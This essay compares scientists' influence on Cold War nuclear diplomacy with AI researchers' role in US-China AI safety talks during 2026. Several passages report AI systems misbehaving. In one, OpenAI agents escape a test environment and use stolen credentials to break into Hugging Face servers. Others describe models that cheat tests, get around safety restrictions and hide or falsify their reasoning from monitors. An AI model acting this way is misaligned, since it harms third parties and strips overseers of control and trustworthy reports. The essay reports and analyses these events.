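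One of the most valuable ideas, turning uranium from old warheads into fuel for power stations, came from private scientists. Cochran, von Hippel and others were holding workshops on what to do with surplus warheads. At one in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on uranium markets, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. He suggested diluting the uranium and selling it as fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy.

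Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The fuel supplied roughly half the needs of American nuclear power stations and earned Russia about $17 billion. The deal is much better evidence of influence than anything from Pugwash, because we know who had the idea, which official took it up and what resulted. Neff had also proposed paying a nearly bankrupt government to do what the Americans wanted.

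### The Chinese exchange

Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the Chinese exchange to a friendship between Yang Fujia, a physicist from Shanghai, and Ray Nix, later a theorist at Los Alamos. They had been research fellows together at Bohr's old institute in Copenhagen. In the early 1980s Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to become the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site. Agnew's hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone without the code from detonating a weapon. Officials in Washington refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

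A formal programme began in 1994. Hecker wanted to start with scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it. Joint workshops started in 1996. The high point was a week in Beijing in June 1998, when the two sides showed Chinese officials a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material. But Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked in these areas, so the permitted subjects were of little interest to most of the scientists the Americans wanted to know.

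Personal contact did not remove all secrecy. In October 1994 Hecker's party toured the academy's laboratories at Mianyang and found their hosts remarkably candid. Hecker did not know that the academy carried out a nuclear test that week. Hui Zhang, the historian of the Chinese tests, says the test was meant to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead.

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 the House set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles, and the committee later began to investigate spying at the weapons laboratories too. The Cox Report concluded in 1999 that China had stolen the designs of advanced American weapons. American agencies then discouraged contact, and the Chinese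 government broke off relations with the American laboratories.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained secret weapons information by spying, though it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also thought the laboratory contacts might have value and recommended a proper assessment of them, but Congress paid no attention. The informant came forward before the first workshop, so the workshops were not the source of what he revealed. Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1980s, but nobody has proved that the laboratory leaked the designs.

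Hecker, who has an obvious interest in defending the exchange, believes that the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how Americans organised weapons research, and that the academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. His account gives critics of the exchange a better argument than the one in the Cox Report, because a rival can gain a lot from learning this without anyone breaking a security rule.

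Attempts to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that China wanted a senior American official to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The Chinese scientists, whom the Cox Report had humiliated at home, would not give way. Even their friends and relatives believed they had succeeded by stealing.

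Work with China's civilian institutes resumed and led to a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe unofficial technical work between Stanford and Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020. Official engagement on nuclear security has since stopped, according to NTI (2026), which held a Track II dialogue at the training centre in July 2026. Russia's weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020.

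### Which safety technology can rivals share?

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. He found that complex technology is harder to share, because sharing it takes trust and exposes secrets. A description may be enough to share a simple safety measure, but a complicated one requires specialists to work together for a long time and discuss how the rival's weapons are built.

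An American can explain the idea of a permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, without revealing much. But helping someone build the lock into a warhead so that a thief cannot bypass it requires discussing the warhead's wiring and design. Seismometers can be shared without that discussion because they sit outside the test site and measure ground motion.

Ding's finding helps explain why the Chinese programme never got as far as warhead safety, which both sets of scientists wanted to discuss. Washington also ruled out the basic research that Hecker had hoped would build the necessary trust. Ding's finding does not explain why the programme ended, because the Cox Report stopped work on simple subjects as well as difficult ones. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the American-Soviet experience with these locks to suggest that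 technical help could also improve a rival's AI, and that risk-management procedures and incident reporting may be safer subjects.

### Scientists or Gorbachev?

Gorbachev deserves most of the credit for what happened before 1991. At Pugwash in 1962, American and Soviet scientists had proposed putting seismic stations on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev had partly accepted the idea. In 1986 Velikhov got approval in a weekend because Gorbachev had already stopped testing and wanted the world to believe him. Under Brezhnev, Velikhov might have had the same ideas but failed to get them approved. Nor could any physicist have borrowed a nuclear-armed cruiser on his own authority.

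After Reagan turned down his moratorium, Gorbachev needed someone to suggest what to do next, and the scientists found him an American partner that did not need Reagan's agreement. American seismologists already in Kazakhstan were harder for Congress to dismiss as propaganda than a Soviet promise of openness would have been. Without Velikhov and Cochran, Gorbachev would probably have shown he was serious in some other way, though perhaps not in time for the House vote that August.

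Amramina and Pilipenko argue in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the seismic project, that private organisations can achieve things politicians cannot. This is true of the agreement to install the stations but less true of a test ban, because the United States went on testing for six more years. Officials also reached their own agreements, including one in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals. Von Hippel and colleagues make a smaller claim, that Gorbachev made the huge cuts in nuclear weapons possible and that they and many others helped. That seems about right, and it is more believable because they had every reason to claim more.

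The uranium deal went ahead after Gorbachev had lost power, so scientists did not always need a reformist leader, but they did need an official with the authority to approve their proposals. Neff found one in Mikhailov. Hecker had willing colleagues in China and supporters in the Energy Department, but after 1999 none of them could get the White House to say that the exchange had benefited the United States.

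## AI researchers, their governments and the US-China talks

In 2004 the White House refused to tell China's weapons scientists in writing that their exchange with American laboratories had benefited both sides. In September 2026 it announced a dialogue with Beijing on the "risks and benefits" of AI, and a line for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other.

By then AI researchers had been warning politicians for more than three years. Most worked for private companies, and no wartime secrecy rules stopped them from talking to senators or reporters, so they got a hearing much more easily than the Chicago scientists had in 1945. American and Chinese experts had also been meeting unofficially since 2019. It is unclear whether any of this changed what the two governments did.

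### Warnings and testimony

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems.

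Congress was already interested. That same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In July Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the same subcommittee. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. These witnesses had easier access to politicians than Szilard, who had needed an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City to meet Byrnes.

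The warnings had some effect, but it did not last. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That May, Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a model. He may have changed his mind, but his own company would have had to wait for that approval. The atomic scientists had ambitions too, but none of them had a business selling bombs.

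### The companies' call to slow down

The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause.

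That request was milder than Szilard's, which may be why so many senior people signed, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Most of the best-known Manhattan Project scientists did not sign Szilard's petition in 1945.

The executives followed on 12 September. Amodei called for slower development and warned that swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). It was unclear how far they would go in limiting themselves (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

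A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown until it has to slow down. The first to slow down would lose customers to the others, and none of the four could commit a Chinese lab to doing the same. Szilard had the same difficulty in 1939, when his secrecy pact could not work without the physicists in Paris. Rival companies that agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law, so they have a practical reason to want the government involved.

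The Trump administration did not want to be involved in that way. It scolded developers for "doomerism" and "globalist governance" proposals and argued that the country had to stay ahead of China, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Trump said that week that "whoever wins AI wins". In 1945 officials could point out that the scientists disagreed among themselves. In September 2026 the heads of the biggest companies and many of their senior researchers didn't get what they wanted, even though they were asking for roughly the same thing.

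### Doubts inside the companies

Two months later, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based this on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

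Her sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

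Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. But neither company dismissed the report. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

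Some employees proposed keeping the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is right, since a company's own staff would still use it to write code and do research. Keeping the models internal would also leave legislators and outside scientists knowing less about what the best systems could do, and the people with the most relevant knowledge would again argue mainly with one another.

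### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after a dispute that grew out of an incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

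An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), included both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said it fired the three over a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

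Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In an open letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors, and said they feared its handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

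The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers could have broken a written rule while doing what they understood to be their job, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked the result. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this happened without seeing the rule and the messages. A private employer does not have to hold a hearing. Oppenheimer did get one in 1954, and although it was unfair, it left a transcript, and a later official could judge it against the commission's written rules.

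The three researchers published their version straight away, whereas security officers had forbidden Rotblat, under threat of arrest, to tell colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. People who dissent at an AI company risk losing their job and perhaps their career in the industry, which is serious but less than the atomic scientists risked.

### Calls for an AI Pugwash

If the leading companies cannot slow down unless their Chinese rivals do too, someone has to talk to those rivals. People who propose an "AI Pugwash" want scientists to go first, because they think unofficial participants can explore ideas their governments cannot yet raise. A similar forum already exists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading Western and Chinese scientists. They include Bengio, Russell, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president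 of the Chinese search company Baidu. By July 2025 the group had met four times and published a statement after each meeting.

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety; governments register the most capable models |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps to make weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
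| Venice, September 2024 | National authorities that can detect AI incidents and prepare a joint plan for severe ones |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers before deployment; red lines that other countries can verify |

The Beijing statement recalled how scientists and governments had coordinated during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. Its red lines are clear enough to test against events. The Hugging Face break-in came close to crossing the one on cyberattacks, depending on how much harm counts as serious. But the scientists could not enforce the red lines, and the Americans among them had much less access to their government than Rabi or Wiesner had.

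The Chinese participants may be better placed to influence their government. Xi Jinping wrote Yao a warm public letter in June 2024, and a month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. The timing suggests that the leadership was at least willing to listen to Yao and his colleagues, but it does not show that they persuaded anyone, because the party tends to supervise powerful technologies whether or not scientists ask it to.

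Companies have also taken part. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the meetings. Keeping them informed was a sensible precaution, given how Churchill had reacted when he learned that Bohr had heard from Kapitza.

Some contact now goes through politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to speak at an event on the dangers of AI. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, published the transcript. Zeng said there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could be kept from causing a catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. He supported a call to stop its development.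 American senators heard nothing comparable from a Soviet physicist in 1946.

### What participants might give away

Talks about AI safety can also help a rival build better AI. Oliver Guest wrote *Topics for Track IIs* (2024) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, to work out what participants can discuss about advanced AI without leaking sensitive information.

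This is difficult because safety research can also make AI models more useful, whereas the seismometers in Kazakhstan did not improve anyone's nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model can help somebody write a computer virus, testers have to get its best performance, and the techniques for doing that also make the model more useful. Similarly, a method for keeping a model obedient is valuable both to a company that wants to sell it and to an army that wants to use it.

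Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping to published research, which American export rules generally exempt, and by agreeing on topics beforehand. They can also invite academics and policy experts instead of the engineers who train the newest models. But these precautions can make the talks less useful. Hecker's exchange with China kept to permitted subjects, which didn't interest most of the scientists he wanted to meet. Participants from outside the leading labs are unlikely to leak much, but they may not know how the newest systems behave.

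Bringing the right experts into the talks has also become harder. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might give away information about China's progress.

They may also have something to gain. In July 2026 former American officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument to use on a sceptical Congress, but it is less helpful if Chinese officials read it, because it confirms that the Americans came to collect intelligence.

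### The safeguards proposed in September 2026

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run the unofficial dialogue closest to nuclear policy. In early September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals that borrow heavily from Cold War arms control. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes them.

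Both worried about an accident that looks like an attack. Suppose one country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity on a military network and responds automatically. The other country's system treats the response as an attack and retaliates. If a nuclear command network is involved, leaders could have minutes to decide whether their rival had acted deliberately.

Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or its most important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack the systems that control them, with further protection for energy, finance and health care. He also wanted the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase for a different amount of machine autonomy.

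The weakness of Sisson's rule is that the victim could not check whether it had been followed. An intrusion looks the same to the victim whether or not a person approved it, and no instrument can detect the difference the way a seismometer detects a nuclear test. Jiang's proposal for a military hotline partly deals with this, since one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, but the other government would have to decide whether to believe it.

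A hotline would also work only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans in a crisis until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. In Jiang's scenario, there would be only minutes to respond. A hotline could still help stop a crisis from getting worse after the first exchange, but it would probably be too slow to prevent that exchange.

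### From the nuclear statement to the incident channel

Official talks on AI have been intermittent since Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. The two leaders agreed at that meeting to hold government talks, but the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that neither side had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold official talks |
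| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | One round of talks, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans to keep control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to launch an intergovernmental dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Next round of the dialogue due in November; agreement on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans to take part in major military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary |

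The Lima statement affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was short and had no way of checking compliance. It was also easy to accept, because no government is known to want a machine to launch its missiles. AI that advises the people who decide raises harder questions. If it warned a general that an attack was under way, a human would still be in control, but might have little reason to doubt the warning and no time to do so. Little further cooperation followed until the Beijing summit of 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

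A few days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices and formally proposed a channel for warnings. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". On 25 and 26 September the governments announced the dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

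The two governments published separate texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely except that the American version uses "super intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The difference is harmless in itself, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments also left open which incidents would count and what each would tell the other.

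The Chinese account added that "AI must be kept under human control". To a safety researcher in California, this sounds like a commitment to prevent AI from escaping its makers, but it may mean more in Beijing. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* discusses an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before a speech by Xi on AI in July 2026. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that the party wants to preserve human judgment and power in general. The party also regards some AI risks as threats to its own rule. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on the phrase and later find that they meant different dangers.

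Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures. It is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between them, or provide for enforcement or verification. Judging it as confidence-building seems fairest. The agreement does almost nothing compared with what the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed in 1946, but that plan was never carried out, whereas governments did adopt modest measures such as hotlines.

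### What Shenzhen settled

On 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

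Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

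Most of what is known about the military agreement comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording shifted. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

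These are different commitments. If the pledge covers any military decision, it would rule out missile defences that fire automatically because people react too slowly. If it covers only major operations, it would let AI do a great deal on its own once a commander has started one. A person who approves a thousand targets in an afternoon, with little time to check each one, would also count as "involved". Jiang had asked for a shared definition in September for this reason. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

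The pledge still goes beyond the one made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. If China confirms Bessent's version, future negotiators can build on it.

Bessent did not describe a session of the new dialogue or say when the channel would open. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised three-way talks on nuclear risks but did not mention AI, although the declaration would have been a natural place to bring Russia into the Lima pledge. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

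### Could a nuclear hotline work for AI?

The most often cited model for the new channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. One is in the State Department and the other in the Russian defence ministry. Staff are on duty around the clock and exchange messages over a secure link in fixed formats, which makes translation quick and leaves little room for misunderstanding. The centres handle routine notices, mostly ones that arms treaties require. Leaders have a separate hotline for crises.

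Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each country tells the other at least a day before it launches a long-range missile, and says where the missile will be launched and where it should come down. The other country is then expecting the launch when its satellites detect it. The notice is easy to send because the government owns the missile and knows its own plans, and it is easy to believe because the other country can check it against the launch.

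An AI incident has none of these advantages. Nobody plans it, so no government can give notice beforehand. The other government may be unable to confirm the explanation. And the government sending the message may know nothing about the incident, which is the main point of Al-Sayed's objection. Companies own frontier AI, and American rules only encourage them to show their models to the government. Some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became known only because companies reported themselves, in some cases months later.

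If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, OpenAI would first have had to notice, work out what had happened and decide to tell Washington. An American official would then have had to understand the explanation and send it to Beijing, where Freeman's description suggests that nobody would respond until the leaders had conferred. Chinese engineers might have found the intruder before any of this was finished and would have seen an attack coming from American computers.

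Al-Sayed concludes that a channel on the nuclear model is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. She worries that it could even distract from the companies' responsibility for failures. "Pointless" is a little strong. Even without new laws, if Beijing asked about an incident, someone in Washington would have to call the company, and a late explanation could still prevent retaliation. But she is right that a government cannot use the channel to give early warning of something it has not heard about. She also sees a possible benefit in the fixed formats. To design a form for AI incidents, officials must decide what counts as an incident and who has to report it, and those decisions could lead to better rules at home.

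The Chinese government has more power than the US government to make companies report incidents. Under cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, network operators must tell the authorities about serious incidents within hours. Beijing may therefore know more about Chinese incidents than Washington does about American ones, but be less willing to share what it knows.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the nuclear centres for serious cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the American election. The equipment worked, but it is much less clear whether the warning restrained Moscow. The episode shows the limits of any such line when one side has caused the incident deliberately.

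### Did unofficial talks shape the official ones?

There is some circumstantial evidence that researchers' proposals influenced the official talks. The Venice statement of 2024 called for national authorities to plan jointly for severe AI incidents, and two years later the governments agreed on an incident channel. Jiang proposed an AI hotline about two weeks before the September summit. Reuters, reporting on his and Sisson's proposals, described their dialogue as one "whose work helps inform official discussions", but it gave no example and said neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

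Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, three American policy researchers travelled to China to discuss the loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) stressed that they had gone as researchers, not as government representatives. At the summit, the leaders agreed to launch official talks. But AI was already on the agenda when the researchers went, so the leaders could have agreed to talk even if the researchers had changed no one's mind.

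The other explanations are at least as good. A hotline is an obvious idea for anyone who remembers the Cold War, and Bessent could have thought of it without a professor's suggestion. The break-ins that began in July gave both governments a reason to want one. The companies' warnings on 12 September, about a week before American officials made their proposal to He Lifeng, gave them another, although the administration publicly mocked those warnings.

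The American half of the 2024 nuclear statement has a clear official origin. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. China's reasons for joining two years later are less clear. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had by then spent five years on AI and national security, so its Chinese members could have helped to make the idea familiar in Beijing. Like Evangelista's account of missile defence, this explanation is plausible but lacks any public record of a participant persuading an official.

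Thomas Neff's uranium deal is much easier to trace from proposal to policy. The AI channel may eventually be traceable too, because Jiang and Sisson published their proposals before the governments had worked out any procedures. The case for influence will be much stronger if the channel's messages use Jiang's distinction between operations that were accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, or if the two armed forces adopt a definition of human control that the dialogue drafted. An agreement merely to have a telephone line would be weak evidence, because anyone could have proposed it.

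## Which conditions decided the outcome, and whether AI meets them

Thomas Neff needed only one deputy minister to start the uranium deal, whereas Niels Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill without success. The table has ten rows for the seven efforts because the Chicago scientists had two very different results and the work of the 1980s and 1990s had three.

| Effort | Audience | Timing | What the scientists could offer | Rival state's interest | Result |
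|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1939-40 | Fellow physicists; Roosevelt | Before any large programme | A secrecy pact; a warning | Germany was starting its own project | American censorship in 1940; a few thousand dollars |
| Bohr, 1944-45 | Roosevelt and Churchill | Before the first test | An argument for early talks | Stalin knew of the bomb; nobody asked him | Both leaders refused |
| Chicago protest, 1945 | Interim Committee; Truman | After the committee had advised using the bomb | A forecast of an arms race | Nobody consulted Moscow | No effect on the bombing |
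| Civilian control, 1945-46 | Congress and the press | While most members were undecided | Explanations of the physics | No rival involved | A civilian commission with strict secrecy |
| International control, 1946 | State Department, then the UN | After Hiroshima | A complete plan | Stalin wanted his own bomb | Moscow rejected it |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Atomic Energy Commission; Truman | Two months after the Soviet test | A technical assessment; a pledge not to build | Moscow was already working on it | Truman overruled them |
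| Pugwash, 1957-72 | Soviet scientists, and leaders through them | Before either side had a large missile defence | An argument about stability | Moscow wanted to save money and improve relations | Two treaties; uncertain influence |
| Test monitoring, 1986 | Gorbachev; Congress | During a Soviet moratorium | Seismometers and people to run them | Gorbachev wanted to prove he was serious | Stations in Kazakhstan; no test ban for years |
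| Uranium deal, 1991-93 | Viktor Mikhailov | As the Soviet Union broke up | A way to sell surplus uranium | Russia needed money | Fuel from about 20,000 warheads |
| Chinese exchange, 1994-99 | Officials and weapons scientists | Before the Cox Report | Ways to guard nuclear material | China wanted American know-how | Ended amid spying charges |

Five conditions might explain why some attempts worked: access to decision-makers, getting involved before positions harden, technical help that governments need, a way to verify an agreement, and a rival with its own reason to agree. None was enough alone. For agreements between states, the rival's interest comes closest to being essential. Technical help seems to have been the most useful thing scientists could offer.

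### Access to the people who decide

Oppenheimer in 1946, Velikhov in 1986 and Neff in 1991 each had access to someone who could act on their proposals. But Bohr and the advisers of 1949 also had access, and their advice was rejected. The opponents of the May-Johnson bill failed to persuade the War Department, then won by going to Congress.

AI researchers can easily get meetings with politicians, but even the heads of the biggest labs could not persuade the White House to support a slowdown in September 2026, so more such meetings would probably change little. Researchers have less access to the rival country's leaders. No AI researcher is publicly known to advise the American or Chinese leader as closely as Velikhov advised Gorbachev, though the Chinese leadership may listen to Andrew Yao.

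### Arriving before positions harden

Franck's committee finished its report after the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb, while the campaign for civilian control reached Congress before most members had formed a view. But Bohr failed even though he acted early, and the seismologists gained access to Kazakhstan after three decades of argument about test bans. How long a dispute has lasted seems to matter less than whether the people in charge are still undecided, and a new leader can reopen an old question.

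The United States has already hardened its position on chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the September talks left out export controls on chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Washington tightened its rules again in November. On many other issues, neither government has publicly committed itself. Neither has said, for example, how large a training run would have to be to worry the other side.

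Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that technical experts should test monitoring tools together before governments take positions on them. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. He concedes that two decades is too long for AI, and wants short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

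Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so the common objection that any AI agreement would be out of date within months is overstated for military AI. This is more reassuring about weapons than about a company's internal models, which could cause trouble without any army adopting them.

### Technical help that governments need

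One condition was that the scientists had something the government needed. Washington learned from the British findings of 1941 what a bomb would take, Gorbachev could use the seismometers to show he was serious, and Neff's idea earned a nearly bankrupt government billions of dollars. The 1949 decision counts against this condition, because Truman overruled his advisers even though they knew as much as anyone about the hydrogen bomb. He could turn to Teller and Lawrence, who wanted to build it. The problem for the signers of Szilard's petition was that they had already delivered what the government needed from them.

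AI meets this condition better than any of the others. The US government depends on private companies to learn what the newest models can do, and it has few people who could check compliance with an international agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in a 2026 report that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls even that optimistic. It recommends giving the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and having it lead a consortium to build verification tools and try to break them.

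However, many of the people with the necessary expertise work for the companies that an agreement would restrain. Cochran and von Hippel did not work for the weapons laboratories whose tests they wanted to monitor. An independent group today would also need hardware to practise on, and one rack of the latest AI chips can cost more than $3 million, according to IFP.

### A way to verify

The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside, and the 1972 treaty relied on satellites and radar. But nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949, although outsiders could probably have detected a test. Governments that want an agreement badly enough can do without verification, as Bush and Gorbachev did when they withdrew nuclear cruise missiles from ships in 1991, but they take a risk. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention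 has no formal inspections, and that the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a weapons programme until defectors exposed the programme.

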